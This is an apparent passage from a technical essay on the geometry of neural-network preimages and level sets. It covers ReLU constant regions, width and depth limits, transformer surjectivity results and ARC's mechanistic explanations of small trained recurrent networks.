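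The preimage of 0 is the origin alone. The output is 0 only when all three weighted sums are at most 0, and since they add up to 0, each must be exactly 0. The preimage of −1 is empty because f is a sum of nonnegative numbers.

The hidden values show which differences between inputs the first layer removes. On a side where only u₁ is on, every point has the hidden values (1, 0, 0), so the first layer maps the whole side to one point. On the next side, where u₁ and u₂ are both on, the hidden values run from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The first layer keeps these points distinct, and only the final sum maps them to the same output.

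With more units, the hexagon becomes a polygon that is harder to tell from a circle. An odd number K of evenly spaced vectors gives a regular polygon with 2K sides, because each unit's line crosses the polygon at two points and makes a corner at both. In a regular polygon with N sides, the corners are 1/cos(180°/N) times as far from the centre as the middles of the sides. The corners of the hexagon are therefore about 15.5 per cent farther out, but with 15 units and 30 sides the difference is only 0.55 per cent. With 75 units it is 0.02 per cent, or about a tenth of a pixel on a plot where the polygon has a radius of 500 pixels.

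Both polygons turn only at their corners, through a total of 360°, in six steps of 60° for the hexagon and 150 steps of 2.4° for the polygon with 150 sides. Between corners, moving in a null direction keeps the output exactly constant, whereas in a smooth network it usually does so only to first order. The corners also limit which methods apply. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* measures lengths in input space by how much the output changes, which requires derivatives at every point. *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) explains that such methods don't carry over directly to ReLU networks, where the geometry is flat within each linear region and changes abruptly between regions.

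### A triangle of inputs with one output

Subtracting 1 inside each ReLU changes the preimage of 0 completely. The new function is

f(x) = ReLU(u₁·x − 1) + ReLU(u₂·x − 1) + ReLU(u₃·x − 1).

Its output is 0 exactly when uₖ·x ≤ 1 for all three vectors. The inputs that meet these conditions form a filled equilateral triangle with sides at distance 1 from the origin, corners at distance 2, and an area of 3√3, or about 5.2.

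The gradient is zero everywhere inside the triangle, so the dimension count for smooth networks, which would predict a curve here, fails. For any value c above 0, the preimage is one-dimensional again. It is a hexagon with three sides at distance 1 + c from the origin and three shorter sides, which cut off the corners, at distance 2 + c. As c falls towards 0, the short sides shrink to nothing and the hexagon approaches the outline of the triangle, but at c = 0 the preimage also includes the whole interior.

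Networks built from sigmoid, tanh or softplus units can't be constant on a region, however small, unless they are constant everywhere, because their outputs are analytic functions (a power series describes them near every point). They can be nearly constant on a region, however. Replacing each ReLU(z) in f with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(10z))/10 gives an output of about 0.000014 at the centre of the triangle and 0.0007 halfway from the centre to the middle of a side. The preimages inside the triangle are then curves (or, at the centre, a point), but their output values hardly differ.

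Only one output value of f has a full-dimensional preimage, but that output isn't rare, because a whole region of inputs produces it.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022), in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions*, calculate how often such regions occur in networks with random weights. (Stargalla and colleagues call the triangle a "zero region", since the constant value is 0.) Three lines in general position divide the plane into seven regions. Each unit is on at one side of its line, and the 2³ = 8 combinations of sides are equally likely. In each of the seven regions, all three units are off for exactly one combination. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three units therefore has a full-dimensional region of constant output with probability 7/8. The remaining combination reverses all three units of the triangle network. All the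 units would then be off only where uₖ·x ≥ 1 for all three vectors, which is impossible because the three dot products add up to 0.

For n inputs and one hidden layer of N units, the probability is

(C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)) / 2^N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from N. With two inputs, it falls to about 5.5 per cent for ten units and 0.02 per cent for twenty. If there are no more units than inputs, it is 1. For a deeper network, the same formula applied to the first hidden layer gives a lower bound, since later layers can add constant regions of their own. Grigsby and colleagues also consider a single given input. If the weights and biases are independent and symmetric about zero, the network is constant around that input with probability at least 1/2^M, where M is the number of units in the last hidden layer.

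### Constant regions in trained models

These probabilities are for random weights, but a trained network with no more first-layer units than inputs also has some input that turns every unit in that layer off, provided the rows of the layer's weight matrix are linearly independent. An image classifier with 784 pixels and 100 first-layer units would therefore have a full-dimensional region on which all its logits are constant. This region might lie entirely outside the allowed range of pixel brightness and so contain no valid image. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, can also keep the output from becoming constant when all the layer's units are off.

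Whether a constant region is a fault depends on the task. The triangle function measures the total amount by which an input exceeds three limits, so 0 is the right output for every input within them, and the task doesn't need to distinguish those inputs. If the true function varied inside the triangle, the constant output would be wrong for some inputs there, and collecting more test data wouldn't change that. If no training data came from the triangle, the constant output would only show how the network extrapolates.

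A constant region also causes practical problems. Atzmon and colleagues use Newton steps to find points on a level set, but steps that start inside the triangle can't reach the output 0.5 because the linear approximation there is flat. Similarly, when all the units of a hidden layer are off for a training example and no skip connection bypasses the layer, a small change to the weights of that layer or any earlier one doesn't change the output. The example then gives no gradient for adjusting those weights.

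Partial collapse needs less extreme conditions. If only q units of some layer are on, the Jacobian has rank at most q, so with n inputs the preimage has dimension at least n − q within that linear region. In the digit classifier described earlier, a layer with only six units on raises the dimension from 774 to at least 778. According to *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, by Li, Zhang and Malik, ReLU makes it possible for two very different inputs to share the same features and therefore the same classification.

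### How layers contract their inputs

Collapse can build up from layer to layer. Carlsson illustrates this with small networks whose layers have the form

x₁′ = ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂ + c), x₂′ = ReLU(bx₁ + ax₂ + c).

One network has three layers with a = 1 and b = 0, so only the bias c differs between layers. The other has six layers with varied weights. In his drawings of the input plane, lines connect inputs that have the same output, and both networks map most of the inputs to (0, 0).

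Suppose each bias in the three-layer network is −1 and the inputs aren't negative. Each layer then subtracts 1 from both coordinates, stopping at zero, so the three layers together map every point with both coordinates between 0 and 3 to (0, 0). The preimage of (2, 0) is the segment where x₁ = 5 and x₂ runs from 0 to 3. A single layer with a bias of −3 would do the same, so the extra depth adds nothing here. With varied weights, the sets of inputs that share an output can bend from layer to layer.

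Carlsson uses these networks to introduce his account of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position of its input, so each row of its weight matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. He lets the shift wrap around at the end, which he considers a negligible change when the filter has around ten weights and the input has around a thousand values. Since all the units also share one bias, their hyperplanes meet at a point where all the inputs are equal, and they form a regular cone around the line of such points. The inputs can't be negative, so they form another cone, bounded by the coordinate planes.

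The layer contracts its inputs most strongly when its cone is nested inside the cone of inputs. For two inputs with a = 1 and c = −1, whether the cones nest this way depends on b. If b is −0.2, the first unit switches at the line x₁ − 0.2x₂ = 1, which moves away from the x₂ axis as x₂ grows, so the strip of inputs that turn the unit off gets wider. If b is 0.2, the line is x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 1, which meets the axis at x₂ = 5. Every allowed input with a coordinate above 5 turns both units on, and the layer is an invertible affine map there. Carlsson calls layers "wasted" beyond such a crossing because they neither contract the inputs nor bend the preimages.

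Carlsson argues that strong contraction limits the variety of shapes preimages can take, and that many layers with small filters are a good compromise, because each layer can bend the preimages a little while its cone stays nested. He suggests this may be why deeper networks perform better. His derivation covers only a single channel (one filter per layer), without pooling (which merges neighbouring values) or subsampling. It also leaves out the final fully connected layers, whose cones need not be nested. Practical networks usually have many channels, and he expects most of his results to extend to them but doesn't prove it.

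He also didn't test whether the layers of trained networks have nested cones, so the link between nested cones and performance is a conjecture. He and his co-authors did examine trained convolutional networks in *On the Geometry of Rectifier Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gamba, Azizpour and colleagues, 2019). They report regularities in how the flat pieces of the networks' preimages are arranged, but describe this evidence as preliminary.

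## What a network's width and depth allow

Some features of a preimage come from the architecture (the number and width of the layers and how they connect), and others come from training. If the first hidden layer has a single unit, the preimages are flat whatever the training data were, so their flatness is not evidence of learning. A feature can be evidence of learning only if the same architecture with different weights could lack it.

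When a network has two inputs, its width affects whether a level curve can form a closed loop. Benfenati and Marta's trained network, with five units in each hidden layer, had a nearly circular level curve. A network with only two units per hidden layer could not have produced that curve, regardless of its depth or training.

### Narrow networks have no closed level sets

Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved the general result that a fully connected network with n ≥ 2 inputs, one output, and no hidden layer wider than n can't approximate any function that has a level set with a bounded component. Each layer in such a network receives only the outputs of the layer before it. Approximating a function means coming within any chosen error of it at every point of any chosen bounded region. A component is bounded if it fits inside some ball,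 as a circle does and a parabola doesn't.

The proof is easiest when every hidden layer is one-to-one, which holds if each has n units, an invertible weight matrix and a one-to-one activation function such as tanh.

The hidden layers then form a continuous injective map h from the input space to a hidden space of the same dimension. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, the image of h is open (it contains a small ball around each of its points) and h has a continuous inverse there. The output depends on one weighted sum of the last hidden values, so the hidden points that give the output y form a hyperplane H. The part of H that lies in the image of h is an open piece of H, and the level set is a copy of that piece, bent but not torn.

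Now suppose a component C of the level set were bounded. Because the network is continuous, C is also closed, so it is compact, which means closed and bounded. Its copy in H is then compact too. But the copy is also open in H, because it is a component of an open piece of H. The only nonempty subset of a hyperplane that is both open and closed is the whole hyperplane, which is unbounded, so C can't exist. (With one input the argument fails, because H is then a single point.)

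One example is the curve tanh x₁ + tanh x₂ = 1, whose image in hidden space is a straight segment without its endpoints. A closed curve would require a straight segment that returns to its start, which is impossible.

### How the theorem reaches ReLU

ReLU isn't injective, so Johnson approximates it with injective functions that output arctan(x)/k instead of 0 for negative x. This output increases with x and stays within π/(2k) of zero. Johnson also pads any narrower layer with extra units of weight zero, then changes any non-invertible weight matrix very slightly to make it invertible. On a bounded region, the resulting injective networks can approximate the ReLU network as closely as desired.

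It remains to show that functions whose level sets have only unbounded components can't approximate a function g that has a bounded one, C, at the value y. Suppose there is a gap between C and the rest of the level set. One can then surround C with a moat on which g differs from y by at least some amount ε. Let f be a network that stays within less than ε/2 of g, and start at a point of C. The component of f's level set through that point is unbounded, so it contains a path that crosses the moat, and f is constant along the path. At the crossing, g is therefore less than ε away from y, which contradicts the choice of ε. (Johnson takes the gap for granted. Simple functions such as the distance from a point have one, but not every continuous function does.)

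The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose a narrow network approximates the distance from the centre of a disc of radius R. It has the same output at the centre as it does somewhere on the edge. The correct values at those two points are 0 and R, so the error is at least R/2 at one of them. A network that always returns R/2 has a maximum error of R/2, and no narrow network can have a smaller one.

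Extra layers can still shrink the area where the error is large. Johnson demonstrated this in the TensorFlow Playground, a web application for training small networks, with one class of points at the centre of the plane and the other in a ring around it. A network with six hidden layers of two units each learned an open boundary that curved around the inner class and left only a narrow neck. A network with a single hidden layer of three units learned a closed boundary, a triangle with rounded corners. The first network could only have learned an open boundary, but the second could have learned either kind.

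If the first layer has fewer units than the input has dimensions, the theorem is obvious. The input can change in some directions without affecting that layer, so every component of every preimage is unbounded. The theorem adds something only when the first layer is exactly as wide as the input. Pixel brightness is limited, so for real images "unbounded" means that the component reaches the edge of the allowed range.

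Skip connections can remove the restriction. Johnson cites a construction by Rojas that has only one unit per layer. It can separate any two discrete sets of points because every unit also receives the original input.

Similar limits apply to decision regions, the sets of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) shows that every connected component of a decision region is unbounded if no layer is wider than the input, both for ReLU and for continuous, strictly monotonic activation functions. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) finds that, for a certain class of activation functions, a network generally needs a width greater than the input dimension to learn a disconnected region. In the experiments, networks that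 were too narrow made confident predictions along a path between pieces that should have been separate. Nguyen et al. warn that an attacker could use such a path to find adversarial examples.

### Any flat-sided shape, given enough units

Without a limit on width, ReLU networks can have level sets of almost any shape. Atzmon and colleagues prove that any hypersurface made of finitely many flat pieces is exactly the zero level set of some ReLU network, provided that it is watertight, meaning that it is the complete boundary of some region. (A hypersurface has one dimension fewer than the input space.)

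If the region is convex, the construction takes one affine function per face, positive on the inner side, and returns the smallest of them. This minimum is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For other regions, one covers the region with convex pieces and takes the largest of their minimums. An L-shaped region made of two rectangles, one 2 wide and 1 high and the other 1 wide and 2 high, with a shared corner at the origin, gives

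f(x, y) = max(min(x, 2 − x, y, 1 − y), min(x, 1 − x, y, 2 − y)).

The rectangles have to overlap. If the L were cut into two rectangles that only touch, f would also be zero along the cut, adding a line through the L's interior to the level set. The general formula in Atzmon and colleagues' proof has this problem because its minimum includes planes that a given piece doesn't use, and each contributes a zero. Leaving those planes out removes the extra zeros.

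ReLU units can compute the minimums and the maximum exactly, since

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

Two more units carry b through the layer as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), so each comparison takes three units. Comparing the L's eight affine functions in pairs takes three hidden layers of 12, 6 and 3 units.

Getting the level set exactly right matters because a network can closely approximate a function and still have a level set with a different shape. In the earlier example, a bias of 0.01 turned three crossing lines into three separate curves. But the weights in the proof are chosen by hand, and the proof gives no reason to expect that training would find them.

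### ReLU decision regions at typical thresholds

Grigsby and Lindsey study networks with one output and a threshold t that separates "yes" from "no". They look at the level set at t and the two decision regions, where the output is above t and where it is below t. All but finitely many thresholds are transversal. The exceptions are the values that the network takes on cells where it is constant. These cells include the corners of linear regions, so a transversal level set never passes through a corner.

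A transversal level set cuts through every cell of dimension 1 or more that it meets, with higher outputs on one side and lower outputs on the other. It is therefore the whole boundary of both decision regions. This can fail when the level set isn't transversal. For example, the triangle network's level set at threshold 0 is a filled triangle, and the region below the threshold is empty.

Grigsby and Lindsey also define two properties of whole networks. A network is generic if the hyperplanes in each layer are in general position, meaning that in n dimensions any p of them meet in a flat set of dimension n − p, or not at all if p is greater than n. A network is transversal if 0 is a transversal threshold for every hidden unit's weighted sum as a function of the network's input. They prove that almost all choices of weights and biases give a network with both properties, and that the exceptions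 have zero volume in parameter space.

This is compatible with constant regions, which random networks have with positive probability, because the value on such a region almost never exactly equals a threshold fixed in advance. In the triangle network, an output bias of −0.1 turns the zero level set into a hexagon, and a bias of 0.1 makes it empty.

They also prove directly that each decision region and the level set are either empty or unbounded when no hidden layer is wider than the input. For example, with two inputs and one hidden layer of two units whose switching lines cross, the possible hidden values fill a quadrant, and every point on its edge has a preimage that contains a ray. The hidden values that produce a given output lie on a straight line. If that line enters the quadrant, it must meet the edge, so the level set contains a ray too. This result is weaker than Johnson's theorem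 because it allows bounded components next to an unbounded one, but its proof doesn't require approximation by injective networks.

One extra unit makes a bounded region possible. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that with n inputs and a single hidden layer of n + 1 units, each decision region at a transversal threshold has at most one bounded component. In the plane, three units switch along three lines. Suppose these lines form a triangle and the region above t has two bounded components. Because the network is affine on every cell, the output reaches its maximum on each component at a corner of the triangle. The side between these two corners is a single cell, so the output changes at a constant rate along it. It is above t at both ends, so it is above t along the whole side, which joins the two components into one. A classifier with two inputs and one hidden layer therefore needs more than three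 hidden units to have two separate bounded "yes" regions.

### What depth adds

Depth allows a network to have many components with few units. Take a network with one input and the layer

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

Between 0 and 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. Two inputs, ¼ and ¾, give the output ½. Applying T again doubles the number of inputs that give ½, since ¼ and ¾ each have two preimages. Ten such layers, with 20 hidden units in total, give a level set of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points. A network with a single hidden layer of m units has at most m + 1 linear pieces, and each piece on which the output isn't constant reaches ½ at most once, so the network would need at least 1,023 units to have the same level set.

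Topologists use Betti numbers to count components, loops and enclosed cavities. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the decision regions of deep ReLU networks can have exponentially more components than those of shallow ones, as Guss and Salakhutdinov had conjectured. Bianchini and Scarselli had earlier found an exponential gap for sigmoidal networks, but only in the sum of all the Betti numbers. Beshkov considers decision boundaries less useful for regression, so *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) studies the Betti numbers of a network's image instead. Its bounds therefore don't apply to preimages.

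These results describe what some choice of weights can achieve. If a deep, wide network has a simple level set with one component, the architecture didn't force that simplicity.

### Which outputs have a preimage at all

A preimage can also be empty, unless the network is surjective. Checking whether a given ReLU network is surjective amounts to a kind of network verification, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). The paper also proves that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

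In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask the question about architectures instead. An architecture is unlikely to be surjective for every setting of its weights, since setting them all to zero often makes the output constant. They therefore call an architecture "almost always surjective" if, for all weights outside a set of zero volume, all outputs outside a set of zero volume have a preimage. Their results cover the main parts of a transformer, the architecture used in most language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and its attention layers combine information from the vectors at different positions.

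| Part of a network | Result |
|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with pre-layer normalization and a skip connection | Surjective for all weights |
| Retention, a simplified "linear" form of attention | Almost always surjective |
| Standard softmax attention alone | Not almost always surjective |
| Two-layer ReLU or GELU network alone | Not almost always surjective |

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. "Not almost always" means that surjectivity fails for a set of weights with positive volume, though it may hold for others. For attention, Jiang and Haghtalab describe weights for which a token's attention weight on itself shrinks as its vector gets longer. The output at the second position then stays bounded whenever the output at the first does, so some pairs of outputs have no preimage.

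The first row of the table matters most, because most modern transformers use this arrangement throughout. Layer normalization shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The block computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is the normalization and f is the attention layer or small network inside the block. However large x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed ball. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so f(LN(x)) never has a length greater than some number M.

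In one dimension, surjectivity follows at once. The output is x plus a bounded continuous term, so it runs from −∞ to ∞ and takes every value in between. In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab rewrite g(x) = y as x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind leaves some point where it is. That point is a preimage of y, and it lies within distance M of y. (The idealized normalization isn't continuous at vectors whose entries are all equal. Real implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which removes the problem.)

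For retention, the proof that every output has a preimage uses a signed count of preimage points, where each point counts as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the Jacobian's determinant. The total, called the Brouwer degree, stays the same as the target output moves, as long as no preimage point escapes to infinity. At each position, the layer reduces to a function of the form Mx + (xᵀNx)x, where M and N are matrices. Changing the sign of x changes the sign of the output, so the preimage of 0 consists of 0 and pairs x and −x. Both points in a pair are counted with the same sign, so the total is odd. An odd total can't be zero, so every target has at least one preimage point. This version of the argument assumes that M and the Jacobians at the preimage points of 0 are invertible, and an appendix covers the remaining cases.

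A composition of surjective blocks is surjective, so the whole stack of blocks in a GPT-style transformer is surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training can't remove harmful outputs from such a model's range. But the theorem also holds for random weights, and they point out that even the identity function is surjective. The existence of a preimage for an output is therefore not evidence that the model learned to produce that output.

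"Output" here means the vectors that leave the last block, not the logits. The smallest GPT-2 model turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, one per token, so almost all lists of logits have no preimage. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every token can get the highest logit. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a token can if its vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector.

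A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats inputs as arbitrary vectors. A language model's user can only type text, and the model looks up a fixed vector for each token. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten GPT-2 tokens, so these prompts produce only finitely many output vectors, while the output space is continuous. For almost every target output, the preimage contains no prompts, only vectors that don't belong to any sequence of tokens. Replacing each vector with that of the nearest token would change the output, possibly by a lot.

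Jiang and Haghtalab state this limit and add that their theorems don't directly cover attacks through prompts. In their demonstration on GPT-2, they also worked with vectors, finding inputs for which the last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training. They conclude that a model's ability to output a text is weak evidence that the text was in its training data, especially when the input is far from normal use.

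The same gap exists in other fields. Jiang and Haghtalab show that when an image generator turns random noise into a picture by deterministic steps, every picture has a noise vector that produces it, but random sampling may practically never draw that vector. For a transformer that controls a robot, almost every sequence of actions has a sequence of observation vectors that leads to it. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest that someone could play such a sequence to the robot as a video, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a camera could record it.

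## A ten-parameter network explained and a 432-parameter one not

Most of the example networks so far had hand-picked weights. Training produces less tidy weights, and very small trained networks are a good test of how much of a network's behaviour we can work out from its weights alone. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks for other researchers to try to explain. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. One family of recurrent networks is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC believes it fully understands a ten-parameter network in this family and more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

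ARC aims to explain why each network is as accurate as it is, and doesn't describe its method as preimage analysis. But with two inputs, accuracy depends only on where the decision boundary lies, and that boundary is the zero level set of Δ, the difference between the network's two logits.

### Six pieces and a boundary

A recurrent network reads its input one number at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short vector that it updates at every step. These networks start from h₀ = 0 and compute

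h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_rec h_t + W_in x_t).

After the last number, the logits are W_out h_n, one for each position in the sequence. The network has no biases. Written out step by step, it is a feedforward ReLU network with one layer per number, except that every layer has the same weights and receives a new input. Its preimages are therefore made of flat pieces, like those of any ReLU network.

The ten-parameter network has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so W_in has two entries and the other two matrices have four each. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the right answer is position 1 when x₀ is greater than x₁ and position 0 when x₀ is less. If Δ is the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0, the network is right whenever Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

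Multiplying everything that enters a ReLU unit by a positive number, and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number, doesn't change the network's output. ARC uses this to rescale the two units until their input weights are 1 and −1. Call the hidden values u and v. After the first number, u = ReLU(x₀) and v = ReLU(−x₀), so at most one of them is positive. After the second number they become

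u′ = ReLU(x₁ − pu + qv) and v′ = ReLU(−x₁ + ru − sv),

and the output is Δ = Bv′ − Au′. In the trained network all six letters stand for positive numbers, with p and s at most 1 and q and r at least 1. This is enough to work out Δ everywhere.

| Sign of x₀ | Final units on | Where | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | u′ only | x₁ > rx₀ | Apx₀ − Ax₁ |
| Positive | Both | px₀ < x₁ < rx₀ | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
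| Positive | v′ only | x₁ < px₀ | Brx₀ − Bx₁ |
| Negative | u′ only | x₁ > sx₀ | Aqx₀ − Ax₁ |
| Negative | Both | qx₀ < x₁ < sx₀ | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Negative | v′ only | x₁ < qx₀ | Bsx₀ − Bx₁ |

Six rays from the origin divide the plane into these six sectors. In each sector, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In the four sectors where only one final unit is on, a₀ and a₁ differ, but this causes no errors because Δ has the right sign throughout each sector.

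The remaining two sectors contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network's boundary lies on this diagonal only if a₀ = a₁, which requires Ap + Br = A + B on one side of the origin and Aq + Bs = A + B on the other. The architecture doesn't enforce either equation, but after training both hold to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

The error rate follows from the geometry of the boundary. In each of the two sectors, the boundary is the ray x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀, whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near 45°, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians, so the two wedges between the boundary and the diagonal have a combined angle of about 1/2,048. ARC tests the network on standard Gaussian inputs (each number drawn independently from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), which are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.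 The chance that an input lands in a wedge is therefore 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the error rate ARC measured. The network errs only when the two numbers are nearly equal. When x₀ is 1, for example, it can be wrong only if x₁ is within about 0.0005 of 1.

### The same boundary with different level sets

Since the network has no biases, Δ(tx) = tΔ(x) for any positive t. The level set for Δ = 8 is therefore the level set for Δ = 4 at twice the size. All the level sets for positive values are scaled copies of one bent line, and those for negative values are scaled copies of another. Each level set for a positive value crosses four of the six sectors. Its slope is close to 1 at both ends, s in one of the middle sectors and r in the other.

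ARC also used its analysis to build a network by hand that is never wrong. It has the same architecture, with p = q = r = s = 1 and every output weight equal to 1 or −1. Because u − v = x₀, the second step gives

u′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v′ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The logits are u′ − v′ = x₁ − x₀ for position 0 and v′ − u′ = x₀ − x₁ for position 1, so

Δ = 2(x₀ − x₁).

The level sets are now parallel straight lines. The two sectors around the diagonal have shrunk to nothing. The other four still have different activation patterns, but Δ is the same linear function on all of them.

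The trained and hand-built networks disagree on only one input in 13,000, yet the trained network's level sets bend and the hand-built network's don't. Level sets can differ in this way even when two networks have exactly the same decision boundary. For example, a network with A = B = 2, p = s = 0.5 and q = r = 1.5 satisfies both equations, so it is never wrong either. Its level set for Δ = 4 follows the line x₀ − x₁ = 1 from the lower left as far as (−2, −3), then runs to (0, −2) and on to (2, 1), where it rejoins the line. Since Δ is 4 at both (2, 1) and (0, −2), softmax gives the right answer a probability of about 98 per cent in both cases. The hand-built network gives it 88 per cent for (2, 1), where the numbers differ by 1, and 98 per cent for (0, −2), where they differ by 2.

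Two networks can also match on every level set but compute their outputs differently. A linear map with no hidden units can return x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ directly. Its logits match the hand-built network's on every input, so all its preimages do too. But the hand-built network first splits x₀ into a positive and a negative part, then does the same with the difference between the two numbers. Deleting its unit u′ would change Δ to 2ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the network would give a tie whenever x₁ was larger. The linear map has no such unit to delete. Finding out how a network computes its outputs therefore requires looking inside it, for example at the preimages of hidden units.

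### Two tests of an explanation

For ARC, an explanation of a network's performance is a "mechanistic estimate", which means an estimate of the accuracy (or the loss) derived from the network's structure instead of measured on examples. Even a crude estimate counts, such as estimating that a network that chooses among ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time, before looking at its weights.

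One of ARC's two tests compares the estimate with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. An estimate passes if its mean squared error is no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least this well, given suitable advice about the network. The wedge calculation passes easily. It takes a handful of operations and is accurate to within 1 part in 13,000, while sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to be as accurate.

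ARC is interested in this comparison because of its work on AI safety. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers training a model to minimize the score that a second model, a catastrophe detector, gives to its outputs. This requires estimating the average score, and random sampling is an extremely slow way to do that when catastrophes are rare.

The other test is surprise accounting, the subject of ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures, in bits, how much of a coincidence remains. A check that had a 1 in 2^k chance of succeeding by luck adds k bits. The total is the surprise in the explanation's own checks plus the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is at most the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

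For the ten-parameter network the bill is short:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer sectors | 4 |
| Two near-equalities, each to 1 part in 2¹¹ | 22 |

The rescaling adds no bits because it would work for any weights, and almost no surprise remains once the near-equalities are known. The total is therefore about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly used about as many, since reaching this accuracy probably required tuning the two near-equalities, but nobody has measured how many bits training used. The count depends on which possibilities one treats as equally likely beforehand, such as a positive or a negative sign for each weight.

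### Why checking every piece stops working

The explanation of the ten-parameter network amounts to checking its six linear pieces one at a time. ARC would not accept this kind of explanation for a much deeper network, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

The number of possible activation patterns grows quickly with the size of the network. In the first step only the sign of x₀ matters, so there are two patterns. With d hidden units, each later step can multiply the number of patterns by up to 2^d. This gives a limit of 8 patterns for the ten-parameter network, which has only six because no sector turns off both u′ and v′. For the 32-parameter network the limit is 512. The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units and takes ten numbers as input, so its limit is 2¹⁴⁵, or about 4 × 10⁴³. Its weights take up 13,824 bits if each is stored in 32 bits, and training can't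 have used more bits of optimization than that. If the network came anywhere near the limit, one bit of surprise per region would add up to far more than 13,824 bits.

Trained networks may have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of regions in a randomly initialized network grows no faster than roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the count stayed on a similar scale during training.

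It doesn't rescue the method here. The 432-parameter network has 160 units once its ten steps are written out, and 160¹⁰ is about 10²², still far too many regions to check. Also, a longer sequence adds inputs as well as steps. With 16 new units for each number, the estimate for n numbers is (16n)ⁿ, which itself grows faster than exponentially. (Hanin and Rolnick's result concerns networks with separate random weights and biases in each layer, so for a recurrent network without biases it is only a rough guide.)

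Sampling, the baseline for any mechanistic estimate, is much less sensitive to the number of regions. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second, and they estimate the network's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

### Thirty-two parameters

The 32-parameter network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Its task has a more complicated geometry than the two-number task, where the inputs with a given right answer form a half-plane. With three numbers, position 1 is right when x₀ > x₁ > x₂ and when x₂ > x₁ > x₀. Any path between these two sets of inputs passes through a tie or through inputs for which another position is right. For a perfect network, the preimage of each of the three answers would therefore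 have two components, ignoring ties.

ARC considers this network too deep to explain only by going through the pieces. It also uses approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one calculation can replace several and the explanation contains fewer surprising checks. Using different sets of symmetries gave two estimates of the accuracy, one needing more computation than the other. ARC reports that it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but is less sure than for the smaller one.

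The analysis again led to a better network, built by hand, that was 99.99 per cent accurate. This is evidence that the researchers had found a good way to do the task with this architecture. It is weaker evidence about the trained network, which makes errors about 150 times as often.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3 per cent of the time. With ten numbers, each position is the right answer on nine separate components, one for each other position that could hold the largest number, which makes 90 components in all. The network has no biases, so its answer depends only on the direction of the input from the origin, as in the two-input case. The errors fill slivers of ten-dimensional space, rather than two thin wedges of a plane, where the regions the network has learned differ from the 90 correct components.

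Since it can't go through the pieces, ARC looks for features, quantities that hidden units compute and that have a simple description. Two units, numbers 2 and 4, depend almost entirely on each other and on the input. With their weights rounded to the nearest whole numbers, they follow the rules

n₂′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄) and n₄′ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄),

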